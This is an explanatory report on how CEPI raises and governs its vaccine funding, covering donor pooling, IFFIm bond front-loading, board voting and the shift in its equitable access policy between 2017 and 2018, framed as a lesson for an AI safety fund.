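# CEPI: pooled state and philanthropic funding, the dispute over its equitable access policy, and what both mean for an AI safety fund

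## Why CEPI was created and what it pays for

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is an international non-profit association that pays companies, universities and research institutes to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases. Its money comes mainly from governments and two charitable foundations, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome. It is based in Oslo, with offices in London and Washington. By July 2024 it had invested in more than 50 vaccine candidates or technologies, according to CEPI's *New vaccines for a safer world* (2024). Its targets include Lassa fever, Nipah and Rift Valley fever, which occur mostly in poorer countries and for which a vaccine would earn a company very little.

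Because CEPI pays before a vaccine exists, it can attach access terms to its money. These are conditions in the funding contract that set who gets the results, when, and at what price. People have disputed how strict those terms should be for most of CEPI's existence. Any fund that pays for research with a mix of public, company and charitable money faces the same question, including funds for AI safety research.

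### Why companies leave these vaccines alone

Vaccine development is slow and expensive, and it usually fails. *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* (Bernasconi, Kristiansen et al., 2019), written mostly by CEPI staff, puts the usual cost at US$500 million to $1 billion over ten years. *R&D for Emerging Infectious Diseases of Epidemic Potential* (Gopinathan, Peacocke et al., 2020) gives a lower range of $200 million to $500 million, but warns that little public data exist to check it. It also gives a vaccine in preclinical research (laboratory and animal work before human trials) less than a 10% chance of reaching the market.

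Companies accept such odds when they can expect steady sales, and the steadiest sales come from routine immunisation programmes. Demand for vaccines against epidemic diseases is much less predictable. Gopinathan and colleagues note that before 2014, eleven of thirteen recent Ebola outbreaks had stayed in rural parts of Uganda or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. SARS killed 774 people, but there has been no outbreak since 2004. A company that had invested in a SARS vaccine in 2003 would have had no buyers two years later.

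That leaves the stockpile, a store of doses that governments or aid agencies buy and hold for an emergency. In an invented but plausible case, a developer spends $500 million and the agencies want one million doses. The developer would have to charge $500 a dose above the manufacturing cost to break even. Health ministries in the countries where Ebola breaks out cannot afford that. *Development of vaccines at the time of COVID-19*, a 2020 paper, lists Ebola, Lassa and Zika among the diseases with no business case for a vaccine.

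Testing adds a further risk. Researchers can at any time run phase 1 trials, which check safety in a small number of volunteers, and phase 2 trials, which check safety and immune response in larger groups. Phase 3 trials test whether the vaccine prevents the disease, so they need an outbreak that lasts long enough to produce a result. Researchers running trials in Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2015 could not determine whether their Ebola vaccines worked because cases fell too quickly. A company may therefore work on a candidate for a decade and still lack the evidence regulators want.

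Companies do respond once an emergency has begun. During the Zika outbreak of 2015–16, large manufacturers set other work aside to make vaccines. But when cases dropped, the market became uncertain, and according to *Zika vaccines and therapeutics*, getting a vaccine licensed came to depend on continued support from governments and other donors.

Governments face a similar problem in filling the gap. A vaccine that stops an outbreak in Guinea makes people in Germany safer whether or not Germany paid for it, so each government has a reason to let others pay, and no world authority can tax them all. The United States was an exception, but only for diseases with military relevance. According to CEPI's *Preliminary Business Plan 2017-2021* (2016), it financed most Ebola research before 2014, largely out of fear of bioterrorism.

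### A vaccine on the shelf

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 made the lack of an Ebola vaccine a scandal. It caused 28,616 cases and killed 11,310 people, mostly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The largest earlier outbreak had caused 425 cases. No vaccine was licensed when the epidemic began, though about fifteen candidates were in preclinical development.

One of them was rVSV-ZEBOV, a weakened animal virus that carries a surface protein of the Ebola virus. *From discovery to delivery* (Herder, Graham and Gold, 2020) traces its history using more than 1,600 pages of Canadian government records. Scientists at Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg invented it, and the government applied for a patent in July 2002. The vaccine protected monkeys, but no company showed interest at first. In 2010 the government licensed it to BioProtection Systems, a small Iowa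 firm that had never brought a product to market. By June 2013 the Winnipeg laboratory had 1,350 doses fit for human trials. The first trial in people began in October 2014, seven months after Guinea declared the outbreak.

In Guinea, researchers vaccinated the contacts of each new Ebola patient, and the contacts of those contacts, either at once or after 21 days. None of the 5,837 people vaccinated fell ill with Ebola ten days or more after vaccination, while the unvaccinated comparison group had 23 such cases.

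CEPI infers from the trial that earlier vaccination could have prevented much of the epidemic. Gopinathan and colleagues claim only that the efficacy trial could probably have happened about six months sooner if phases 1 and 2 had been completed beforehand. Their estimate is safer because even a candidate vaccine with complete safety data would have needed an efficacy trial and far more than 1,350 doses.

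CEPI's founders attribute the shelving of the vaccine to missing commercial incentives, but Herder and colleagues blame the decision to hand a public invention to a weak company. BioProtection Systems sent Canada none of the written progress reports that its licence required. When the manufacturer Canada had hired to make the doses suggested that the company consult the US regulator, it took a year and a half to arrange a meeting. The company also had public funding, receiving about $9.7 million from US agencies between 2008 and 2013 for all its work. The records come from the government's side, so the company's reasons remain unclear. The two explanations are compatible, but the second suggests that money alone would not have been enough and that somebody also had to be able to insist on progress.

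### From one Davos meeting to the next

Several expert panels reviewed the epidemic and called for a better way to develop such vaccines in advance. The idea of a dedicated coalition took shape in January 2016 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Task teams from governments, industry, universities and civil society then worked out what it should fund. The founders set up the association in August 2016, with a temporary secretariat at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, and launched it publicly at Davos in January 2017.

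CEPI had five founders: the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the World Economic Forum. Six large manufacturers (GlaxoSmithKline, Merck, Sanofi, Johnson & Johnson, Pfizer and Takeda) also took part in the planning, and by late 2016 they were assessing which technologies, staff and factories they could contribute. So some of the companies CEPI might later negotiate with had helped design it. Its mission was to finance and coordinate vaccine development "especially in cases where market incentives alone do not achieve this".

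### What the money buys

Universities and public agencies already paid for early discovery, and bodies such as Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, paid for delivery. CEPI chose to fund the stages in between, from late preclinical work to the end of phase 2, and a small stockpile of unlicensed doses ready for an efficacy trial when an outbreak came. Under its business plan, CEPI aimed to bring four to six vaccine candidates through these stages in five years for $600 million to $1 billion. It expected to start with seven to nine because some would fail.

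Under its early awards, CEPI pays in stages, and the recipient must reach agreed milestones before CEPI releases the next part. Wellcome's *CEPI can develop new vaccines to fight epidemics* lists $10.4 million for the first phase of a Lassa vaccine project at the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative, with options that could raise the total to $54.9 million over five years. Canada had not held BioProtection Systems to comparable requirements, at least in practice.

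CEPI also pays for things that no single vaccine developer would supply. It has collected blood serum from Lassa survivors in four West African countries to make a common antibody standard, without which researchers cannot easily compare vaccines. It funds vaccine technologies, called platforms, that developers can adapt quickly to a new virus. It invests in manufacturing capacity as well. Its strategy for 2027–2031 includes access to regional production capacity for one to two billion doses, as Ehigiator (2026) reported in *CEPI Unveils Five-Year Strategy to Strengthen Global Pandemic Preparedness, Seeks $2.5bn Investment*.

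CEPI has since begun to fund vaccines beyond phase 2. In December 2025 it put $54.3 million into late-stage development of Moderna's bird flu vaccine after the United States had cancelled more than $700 million in funding, according to Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026). It is also paying for an efficacy trial of a vaccine against Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus that caused the 2014 Ebola epidemic, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Bundibugyo epidemic there has infected more than 12,000 people since health officials declared it in May 2026. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reports more than 6,000 deaths, and CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports nearly 6,000 confirmed deaths.

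The first vaccine made for this virus entered the trial on 30 November, between six and seven months after the declaration. This was faster than in Guinea, where the same step had taken about a year. But nearly ten years after CEPI's launch, there was again no approved vaccine when the epidemic began.

### Paying for research or paying for doses

Economists distinguish "push" funding, which pays for research up front, from "pull" funding, which rewards a result through a prize or a guaranteed purchase. CEPI mostly provides push funding. In August 2026, for instance, it promised the Egyptian company Minapharm up to $16.5 million to take a Bundibugyo vaccine through preclinical work and into phase 1 (CEPI, *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials*, 2026). Because this money is paid up front, the public bears much of the loss if the vaccine fails.

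Pull funding avoids that loss because the buyer pays only if the developer succeeds. But the developer must find the money for years of work, which a university or small company often cannot do, and must trust that the buyer will still be there at the end. Push funding allows work to start that otherwise wouldn't, and milestones limit how much the funder loses if a project goes badly.

The funder also has more bargaining power if it pays early. A developer with a promising candidate and no money for trials gives up little by agreeing to an affordable price, because without the funder there may be no vaccine to sell. Once the vaccine is approved and an outbreak is under way, every health ministry wants it and the research money has been spent. The funder can then only ask for an affordable price, unless the developer agreed to one in a contract at the start. For this reason, Gopinathan and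 colleagues argue that CEPI should set access conditions when it invests and make them apply to the vaccine through every later stage.

This leverage is limited, though, because a large manufacturer has more profitable uses for its factories and can decline the money. CEPI knew this from the beginning. In the same business plan that said price should not be a barrier to access, it also promised to cover developers' direct and indirect costs and to let them share in any profit in proportion to their risk. Setting a price early is also difficult, because at the preclinical stage nobody knows what a dose will cost to make. An early contract can more easily settle how to calculate a price than what the price will be, and CEPI's first access policy, of February 2017, took that approach.

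### Patents, know-how and licences

Besides agreeing on a price, a funder needs rights to the technology if it wants someone else to make the vaccine should the first developer give up. The Canadian Ebola vaccine is an example of what those rights consist of.

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Know-how is the practical knowledge of how to make the invention, much of which never appears in a patent. Canada owned the patent on rVSV-ZEBOV, but the German manufacturer it hired, IDT Biologika, failed twice to produce material fit for human trials before it succeeded.

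A licence is permission to use intellectual property (IP) on stated conditions. Canada's 2010 licence required BioProtection Systems to make reasonable efforts to commercialise the vaccine, and it reserved Canada's right to use the invention in a humanitarian emergency. It set no terms on price. It also allowed the company to sublicense the vaccine, or pass its rights to another firm, without asking Canada first. In November 2014 the company sublicensed the vaccine to Merck for $50 million. Herder and colleagues found that Canada was entitled to about C$205,000 for each approved product and a low single-digit percentage of sales.

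Funding contracts also need to distinguish background IP from project IP. Background IP is IP that the project needs and that the awardee held before the contract or made outside it. Project IP is created with the fund's money. Had CEPI existed in 2010 and paid BioProtection Systems to prepare the vaccine for trials, the company's rights under the Canadian patent would have been background IP, and any new production method that came out of the work would have been project IP. A funder with rights only to the project IP would have had rights to the new method but no permission to make the vaccine. This situation is ordinary. Minapharm's Bundibugyo candidate, for example, also relies on a platform that the company already owned.

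### Timeline

- **March 2014:** Guinea declares an Ebola outbreak.
- **July 2015:** Researchers in Guinea report that rVSV-ZEBOV protects against Ebola.
- **January 2016:** Plans for a vaccine coalition take shape at Davos.
- **January 2017:** CEPI launches at Davos.
- **December 2018:** CEPI replaces its first access policy.
- **December 2019:** US regulators approve rVSV-ZEBOV under the name Ervebo.
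- **January 2020:** CEPI begins to fund COVID-19 vaccines.
- **February 2026:** CEPI presents its strategy for 2027–2031.
- **November 2026:** The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo virus enters an efficacy trial.

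## How governments, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome pool their money

A developer that signs with CEPI deals with one funder and one set of access terms, although the money comes from more than 30 governments, the European Commission and a few charities. Each donor has its own budget calendar and reasons for giving, but they pay into a general fund and let CEPI choose the projects. This pooling spares the developer from negotiating with each donor and spreads the cost of failed vaccines across all of them. It also prevents any single donor from deciding what CEPI demands of companies in return.

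### From a pledge to a project

A contribution begins as a pledge, a public promise that a minister or foundation often announces at a summit. It becomes payable only when the donor and CEPI sign a contribution agreement, a contract that sets the amounts and dates. CEPI's *Investors Overview* (2023) lists pledges and signed agreements separately. By 20 December 2023, Canada had signed for $14.90 million of the $73.76 million it had pledged for 2022–2026, and the United States for $105 million of $150 million. Across all donors, about 7% of the money pledged for the period was not yet covered by a signed agreement.

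CEPI encourages donors to sign funding agreements by making full membership of its council of donors depend on them. Under the *Investors Council Terms of Reference* (2022), a donor that has announced money but signed nothing may observe the council for up to six months, without a vote. It becomes a full member once it has an agreement whose first payment is due within three months, the board has approved its membership, and its representative has dealt with the confidentiality and conflict-of-interest paperwork. A member that misses a payment becomes an observer again, and loses its place if it still hasn't paid after six months.

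The money can reach CEPI in three ways. A donor can pay CEPI directly, or it can pay into a trust fund at the World Bank. The Bank holds the money and transfers it when CEPI asks, but does not choose projects. A finance ministry may prefer this route because it already deals with the Bank and trusts its accounts. Some governments have instead paid through the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), which raises money before governments pay by selling bonds backed by their promises of future payments.

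Once the money is in the general fund, the size of a project determines who must approve it. CEPI's Executive and Investment Committee can approve investments of up to $50 million, and larger ones normally go to the board (CEPI, 2026). CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2025) also require the donors to approve any single investment above $100 million before the board decides. An award the size of the $16.5 million for Minapharm's Bundibugyo vaccine therefore needs only the committee's approval, while one the size of the $54.3 million for Moderna's bird flu vaccine would normally go to the board but not to the donors. After approval, CEPI signs the funding contract and pays in stages, so money promised at a summit in 2022 may pay for a trial in 2026.

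### Earmarks and budget years

A donor can earmark its money, restricting it to a named purpose such as Ebola vaccines or work on COVID-19. The effect depends on what CEPI would have done anyway. Suppose CEPI has $100 million and plans to spend $50 million of it on Ebola. If a donor has earmarked $40 million of this for Ebola, CEPI can use that money first, add $10 million from the rest and spend as planned, so only the paperwork changes. If the donor has earmarked $70 million, CEPI must move $20 million out of Lassa, Nipah or other work it had judged more useful.

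Small earmarks for popular purposes therefore do little harm. Earmarks cause problems when many donors favour the same disease, usually the one in the news, because the remaining unrestricted money then has to cover everything else. That includes the antibody standards and platform technologies described earlier, which few donors would publicise.

The United States currently comes close to this kind of giving. According to KFF's fact sheet *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025, updated August 2026), it has pledged $50 million to CEPI's special appeal for research on Bundibugyo but provides no regular funding. The appeal helps with the current epidemic, but CEPI cannot count on it to prepare for the next one.

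Budget rules can restrict money even when a donor names no disease. According to CEPI's *Invest in innovation*, CEPI draws on health, science, development and security budgets, and each has its own rules for what it can fund. Aid money must mainly serve the welfare of developing countries, so a development ministry needs to show that a vaccine will reach people there, which gives it a direct interest in CEPI's access terms. A science ministry can justify the same grant because it pays for research, and a health ministry because it protects the country's own citizens. These ministries may agree to fund a Nipah vaccine but disagree on how hard CEPI should bargain over its price.

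Timing is the other difficulty. Parliaments mostly approve funding one year at a time, while developing a vaccine takes about ten years. Some donors cannot commit even for the five years of a CEPI fundraising round. At the replenishment summit of March 2022, several countries pledged for less than the full five years, and CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, told reporters he hoped they would extend their support later, according to Devex's *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*. CEPI could in principle borrow to cover the gap, but its articles require three-quarters of all board members to agree before it takes on any debt. IFFIm offers a way for another body to borrow instead.

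### How front-loading works

Front-loading means borrowing against donors' future payments so that the money can be spent now. Its cost follows from the formula for present value. If a donor will pay an amount P at the end of each of n years, and lenders want interest at a yearly rate r, those payments are worth today:

PV = P/(1 + r) + P/(1 + r)² + … + P/(1 + r)ⁿ = P × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] / r

If a donor pledges $20 million a year for five years and lenders charge 3%, the first payment is worth 20/1.03, or $19.42 million, today. The later ones are worth $18.85 million, $18.30 million, $17.77 million and $17.25 million, because lenders wait longer for them. Together the payments would raise about $91.6 million. The donor still pays $100 million, and the $8.4 million difference is interest. At 6%, the same payments would raise only $84.2 million.

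The value of the trade depends on what the early money makes possible. CEPI has given up $8.4 million for nothing if a vaccine trial would achieve the same result five years later, but the interest is trivial if having the money early means a vaccine is ready when an outbreak arrives in the third year.

### Norway's vaccine bonds

Norway was the first to use this route for CEPI. It had committed 1.6 billion Norwegian kroner (NOK) for 2017–2025, but NOK 600 million was not due until 2022–2025, and CEPI expected to need it sooner. Gavi's board paper *IFFIm and CEPI* (2018) records that Norway asked for help in May 2018. Gavi had to be involved because IFFIm exists to fund Gavi's programmes.

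Under Gavi's plan, Norway would fund CEPI, which is based in Oslo, indirectly through Gavi and IFFIm. Norway would sign a binding grant agreement with Gavi, and Gavi would assign the pledge to IFFIm, which would pool it with other governments' pledges. CEPI would apply to Gavi for the money as if it were one of Gavi's programmes. After a review group had assessed the application and IFFIm's board had approved the funding, IFFIm would sell a bond and pass the proceeds to Gavi, which would pass them to CEPI under a further grant agreement. Norway would then pay IFFIm in four yearly instalments of NOK 150 million, and IFFIm would use its income from such grants to repay the bondholders. CEPI also had to send Gavi and IFFIm an annual report and a half-yearly update, in addition to the reports it already owed its own donors.

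IFFIm sold the bond on 18 July 2019 (IFFIm, 2019). It had a face value of NOK 600 million and paid no interest. Investors bought it for 93.892% of face value, which raised about NOK 563.4 million. According to AMWatch's *SEB joins Canada's TD Bank to issue NOK vaccination bond*, IFFIm would repay a fifth of the face value each year from March 2021, and the buyers included a Japanese life insurer and a Norwegian pension fund. With that repayment schedule, the discount gave buyers a return of about 1.75% a year.

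Getting the money early therefore cost about NOK 36.6 million, or 6% of the pledge, plus the transaction costs, which came out of the proceeds. Repayments began a year before Norway's first instalment was due under the 2018 plan. If Norway kept to that plan, IFFIm's common pool must have covered the first repayment.

The exchange rate probably mattered more than the interest. Gavi valued the pledge at about $77 million in 2018, while IFFIm (2020) put the bond at $65 million. The discount can explain at most about $5 million of that difference, and most of the rest must come from a weaker krone. CEPI also carries this risk with ordinary contributions, because it pays many awardees in dollars but collects its income in its donors' currencies.

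Norway did the same on a larger scale in June 2020, when it pledged NOK 2 billion, then about $200 million, for CEPI's work on COVID-19 vaccines. The money again went through IFFIm and Gavi, but this time Norway would pay over ten years. IFFIm sold the bond at 94.92% of face value, which raised about NOK 1.9 billion before costs.

IFFIm, which sells the bonds, says that they let Norway support pandemic preparedness "without compromising its fiscal discipline" (IFFIm, 2025). Norway's pledges were legally binding, so the state took on the obligation when it signed, although the spending only appears later in its budget. Norway's government is rich enough that it could have paid at once and saved CEPI the interest, if its budget rules and politics had allowed it.

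The greater drawback is that money spent in 2019 is no longer available in 2022–2025. Front-loading does not increase a donor's total gift, so CEPI has to replace the income it has already used. In Norway's case, the 2020 bond runs until April 2030 and will overlap for years with the country's new pledge.

Pledging through IFFIm does not guarantee speed either. Spain promised money this way in May 2020, and the arrangement was still incomplete more than three and a half years later. CEPI and Spain agreed to move the pledge from the 2017–2021 period to the next one.

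### The philanthropic share

CEPI announced $460 million at its launch in January 2017. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome had promised $100 million each. Together they accounted for 43% of the opening fund, but their share has been much smaller since.

| Period | Foundations and other private donors | All donors | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, January 2017 | $200 million | $460 million | 43.5% |
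| 2017–2021 | $237.33 million | $2,160.83 million | 11.0% |
| 2022–2026 | $348.89 million | $2,097.07 million | 16.6% |

The figures for 2017–2021 come from CEPI's list of December 2023, and those for 2022–2026 from its list of September 2025. The share fell because governments gave so much for COVID-19, and CEPI counts that money in the first period. Saudi Arabia alone gave $150 million, more than either foundation gave in that period. The Gates Foundation's listed contribution rose from $120.00 million in the first period to $155.28 million in the second, and Wellcome's rose from $88.56 million to $192.35 million.

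Almost all of the private money comes from the Gates Foundation and Wellcome. Other private donors gave $28.77 million in the first period, including $8 million from the software company Avast and about $1 million each from Nestlé and a Japanese bank. They account for $1.26 million in the second period.

Germany is the largest donor, with $697.03 million over both periods by December 2023, more than the two foundations have given together. India, one of the five founders, is not on the list of donors.

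### Short of the $3.5 billion plan

CEPI sought $3.5 billion for 2022–2026 and had raised $2,097.07 million, or 60%, by September 2025. Even that total overstates the new money, because it includes funds that donors gave in 2021 for the global COVID-19 response. CEPI counts these as down payments on the 2022–2026 period, according to the notes to its December 2023 list.

According to the notes, CEPI counts a pledge as a "contribution" once it becomes a signed agreement, even if some payments under that agreement are still to come. CEPI converts those future payments into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the pledge, so it receives less than it listed if the pound or the euro falls before the money arrives. In December 2023, the listed contributions included Spain's $85.25 million, although the IFFIm arrangement was still unfinished.

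These rules may explain why some donors' amounts are higher in the list than at the summit. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome together announced $300 million in January 2022, but the list credits them with $347.63 million. The UK pledged £160 million, worth about $211 million at the time, and the list credits it with $233.90 million. Japan pledged $300 million, and the list shows the same amount.

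Between December 2023 and September 2025, the total raised for the period grew by less than $100 million, and private funding did not increase. So CEPI had raised most of the period's money by the end of the second year, and it operated on about three-fifths of its intended budget for the remaining three years.

### Raising money for 2027–2031

CEPI's plan for its next period, CEPI 3.0, costs $3.6 billion, barely more than the previous plan in nominal terms and less after inflation. CEPI intends to spend 60% of the programme money on vaccines and the study of virus families. Platforms and international networks would get 15% each, and 10% would go to shared work such as biosecurity and the use of AI in vaccine development.

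At the launch in February 2026, CEPI reported that it had secured $1.1 billion and asked for $2.5 billion more. According to Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*, the secured money includes early pledges and funds carried over from the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and other philanthropic backers for some of CEPI's existing vaccine programmes. The carried-over funds will keep current projects going but leave little room for new ones.

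New pledges have come slowly. At the World Health Assembly in May 2026, CEPI (2026) announced that the European Union had committed €73.7 million through Horizon Europe, its research programme, and that Singapore had pledged $12 million. On 21 September, CEPI (2026) announced $240 million from Ethiopia, Norway and the UK. Norway's NOK 1 billion ($106 million) and the UK's contribution of up to £100 million ($134 million) account for all of it. Ethiopia promised to continue its support without naming an amount, and it had given $0.30 million in each of the earlier periods.

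The most recent pledges total about a third of a billion dollars, roughly 13% of the $2.5 billion that CEPI is seeking. The UK offered up to £100 million, 37.5% less than the £160 million it pledged in 2022. It made the offer four months into an Ebola epidemic, when the need for CEPI should have been especially clear.

US funding is the largest uncertainty. The United States has given $217 million since its first contribution in 2020, including $100 million in the 2024 budget year. That total is about 6% of everything CEPI has received. KFF reports that the Trump administration has provided no regular funding since taking office in January 2025, even though Congress has continued to appropriate money for CEPI.

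The American position is also unclear. KFF found CEPI's contract on a list of terminated aid awards, but CEPI says it never received a notice of termination. CEPI was not among the 66 international organisations from which the United States withdrew in January 2026, but the administration's global health strategy does not mention it. A donor in this position is of little use to a fund that signs contracts lasting several years, because the fund can't spend the money or assume it won't come.

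### Who votes

CEPI's board has twelve voting members. Governments and international organisations that invest in CEPI hold three of the seats, and non-profit investors hold one. The other eight members are independent and sit as individuals. A board committee nominates them and the board ratifies its choice, according to CEPI (2026), so the board chooses most of its own voting members.

The four board members elected by investors cannot pass an ordinary decision if the eight independent members oppose it. They can block the few decisions that need three-quarters of the board, such as taking on debt, settling a lawsuit or merging with another organisation. Like all board members, they must use their own judgement and act in CEPI's interest, so a Norwegian official on the board is not supposed to vote simply as Norway's government instructs.

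The Investors Council represents CEPI's donors. CEPI invites each contributor to the general fund to join, with one representative, for as long as its commitment lasts. The council elects the board's four investor members, with governments and foundations voting separately for their own seats. It also advises on how CEPI monitors its work, and its members receive board papers at the same time as the board. Changing CEPI's articles requires a majority of the council's members, a majority of the independent members, and two-thirds of all members combined.

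Its strongest power is the vote on investments above $100 million. A proposal passes only if it wins more than half of the votes cast and the donors in favour also account for more than half of the money. In calculating each donor's share of the money, CEPI counts commitments for the current period in full and those for earlier periods at half. By December 2023, for example, Germany had signed commitments of $330.08 million for 2022–2026 and had given $366.95 million before that period, so its weight was 330.08 + ½ × 366.95, or about $514 million.

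If every donor on the December 2023 list is counted as a member, Germany had 17.5% of the weighted money. Germany, Japan, the UK and Norway together had 58%, enough to block any large investment. They could not approve one alone, because they would also need a majority of members, a requirement that gives small donors such as Lithuania and Iceland some influence. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome together had 15.4%, so they could neither block nor approve a large investment by themselves.

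Industry has no seat of its own on the board. Under the articles, the board must consider companies' views, alongside those of governments, academics and civil society groups. Companies can donate, but only public and non-profit donors can hold the investor seats. The three companies named on CEPI's donor list gave less than half a percent of the money for 2017–2021, and none of them makes vaccines. The articles don't bar someone with a career in the vaccine industry from holding an independent seat, which is probably the easiest way for the industry's perspective to be represented in the board's votes.

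Civil society groups are in a similar position. Médecins Sans Frontières no longer has a board seat. The World Health Organization may attend and speak at board meetings but not vote. The board's Equitable Access Committee oversees access terms. So most of the people who decide how hard CEPI bargains with companies are independent members whom neither the donors nor the intended users of the vaccines elected.

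### Do the foundations have too much influence?

Critics of philanthropy in global health often argue that large foundations steer public money. They say a foundation pays a minority of the cost, helps design the institution, and then sits on its board while taxpayers cover the rest. The distribution of board votes at CEPI only partly supports this criticism. Non-profit donors supply about a sixth of the money and have one of the twelve votes, while governments supply five-sixths and have three. Both groups have a smaller share of the votes than of the funding, but non-profit donors have about 1.7 times as many votes per dollar as governments.

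The way the seats are filled further favours the Gates Foundation and Wellcome. They provide nearly all the non-profit money, so in practice the foundation seat goes to one of them or to someone they both accept. Germany contributes about as much as the two combined, but it must compete with more than 30 other public donors for one of three seats.

The critics have a better case about influence that does not depend on votes, though it is harder to measure. Both foundations helped to found CEPI, and they supplied more than two-fifths of its money when it was choosing its first diseases and writing its first access policy. The Gates Foundation is also a major funder of Gavi, which may later buy vaccines that CEPI funds. A programme officer who knows both organisations well can shape a proposal long before the board sees it. None of this shows that the foundations have made CEPI do anything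 governments did not want, and governments with far more money in the pool could have objected.

In return, the foundations give CEPI things that governments find hard to provide. They announced their pledges two months before the 2022 summit, which gave CEPI commitments to show hesitant ministries. Their money does not depend on a yearly vote in parliament, and some of it is now funding existing projects into the next period. A foundation can also lose $50 million on a failed Lassa vaccine without having to defend the loss to voters.

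Governments can give more than foundations, and in 2020 they also gave quickly. Foundations could not have replaced that money, and they could not cover the current shortfall against the $3.5 billion plan either. If the Gates Foundation and Wellcome doubled their contributions for 2022–2026, the extra $348 million would cover about a quarter of it.

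## What the access policy said in 2017 and after December 2018

CEPI's donors leave negotiations with companies to CEPI's staff, and the access policy sets out what the staff should negotiate for. CEPI adopted its first policy on 20 February 2017, a month after its launch at Davos. According to CEPI's *You can't beat epidemics without equitable access to vaccines*, an interim board approved the policy and asked for a review after one year. In December 2018 the board replaced it with a two-page statement. CEPI called this a change from a "rules-based approach" to a "principles-based approach", according to KFF's *CEPI Board Addresses MSF Concerns Over New Equitable Access Policy*. The statement applied to a large programme, and *Finding equipoise* (Huneycutt, Lurie and colleagues, 2020) puts CEPI's commitments by December 2019 at up to $706 million.

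A company's obligations to CEPI come from the contract it signs, not directly from either policy. CEPI and CureVac's *Framework Partnering Agreement* (2019), which funds vaccine work at the German company CureVac, gives its own terms precedence over CEPI's policies. The policy still matters because it sets the minimum that CEPI's negotiators must obtain and gives outsiders, who usually cannot read the contracts, a standard to hold CEPI to.

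| Matter | Policy of February 2017 | Policy of December 2018 | What became of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a licensed vaccine | CEPI and the awardee agree on how to calculate the cost and set limits on the price | The price must not limit access and must be sustainable for the manufacturer | Loosened; the method moved into contracts |
| Stalled projects | CEPI has step-in rights | No step-in rights | Moved into contracts |
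| Project IP | CEPI does not own it but has access to it | No rule on access | Moved into contracts |
| Background IP | CEPI has access to what the project needs | No rule on access | Moved into contracts |
| Financial returns | CEPI receives a share | CEPI receives a share or an equivalent benefit | Kept; contracts set the amount |
| Contract summaries | CEPI publishes them unless the board approves an exception | CEPI can withhold one without a board vote | Loosened |
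| Exceptions for awardees | CEPI can agree to them case by case | Every awardee must accept the principles | Dropped |

### What CEPI had to obtain in 2017

The 2017 policy had three parts, on equitable access, shared risks and benefits, and the management of IP. The equitable access part covered the vaccine's price and allowed CEPI to use its step-in rights if an awardee stopped work. The awardee would then have to share its information, know-how and materials so that CEPI could take over the project or give it to another developer. The know-how mattered because, as with Canada's Ebola vaccine, a patent alone is not enough to start production.

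CEPI let awardees keep the patents on whatever they invented with its money, as long as CEPI could use them. CEPI also had to secure access to the background intellectual property that each project needed.

The part on shared risks and benefits gave CEPI a share of the financial returns. CEPI pays for the early work, when most candidates fail, so it would get some of the money if one unexpectedly sold well.

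The policy was "rules-based", but CEPI could agree to exceptions for individual awardees. A company with a good reason to refuse one of the terms could still be funded. CEPI's staff started from the written terms, however, and had to justify leaving one out.

### The two pages of December 2018

The new policy begins by defining equitable access in an outbreak to mean that suitable vaccines are "first available to populations when and where they are needed" to stop it, "regardless of ability to pay". This wording comes from CEPI's *Programme Document* (2019), which CEPI updated that April. The document did not go to the board, but it draws largely on papers the board had approved.

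The word "first" is the most demanding part of the definition. It means that people near the outbreak should get doses before a rich country that wants them for its own reserve. The definition does not specify how many doses those people should get or how soon. It applies only during an outbreak, so it does not cover vaccines sold to tourists at other times.

CEPI then commits itself to three ways of achieving access:

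1. It funds vaccine development and keeps stockpiles of unlicensed doses, which people in an outbreak receive free of charge.
2. It works with other organisations to get the vaccines licensed, which includes finding money for the large trials that regulators require.
3. It works with other organisations to buy, allocate and deliver licensed vaccines at an acceptable price.

CEPI controls only the stockpiles, so it is clearly at fault if it has promised one and there are no doses when an outbreak comes. If a licensed vaccine is too expensive, CEPI can reply that the manufacturer, the buyers and the health agencies shared responsibility for the price. This is partly fair, because CEPI was set up to develop vaccines and other bodies buy them. But nobody can say in advance what CEPI must do to meet its commitment on licensed vaccines.

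The clause on open data is firmer. CEPI promises to "ensure" open access to data, results and publications from the work it funds, but only to "facilitate" access to materials. In the quarterly report form in its CureVac contract, CEPI asks the company what it plans to publish and how it will comply with the open access requirements.

Open results let other scientists judge whether a vaccine works and can save a second team from repeating a failed experiment, but they do not give that team the know-how to manufacture the vaccine. So the data clause cannot replace the step-in rights, which also covered manufacturing know-how.

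CEPI also continued to claim a share of any commercial benefit. The *Programme Document* allows it to take money or an equivalent benefit in proportion to its investment, and any money goes back into the fund for other projects. In the CureVac contract, commercial benefits include priority review vouchers, which the US government awards to developers of certain neglected vaccines and drugs. A company can sell its voucher or use it to get a faster review of another product. It can therefore profit from a vaccine that almost nobody buys, and CEPI had a claim on part of that profit.

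Every awardee must accept these principles. This is stricter on paper than the 2017 policy, which allowed case-by-case exceptions, but awardees now have much less to accept. A company that would have asked for an exemption from step-in rights can now negotiate over the contract instead.

### From a price limit to a price standard

The 2017 policy did not name a price. It required CEPI and the awardee to agree on how to calculate the vaccine's cost and to limit what the company could charge. A generous calculation would have met this requirement, so the limit could still have been high. *Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)*, a critical profile of the fund, contrasts this with the later policy, under which CEPI sets prices in collaboration with others in the global health community.

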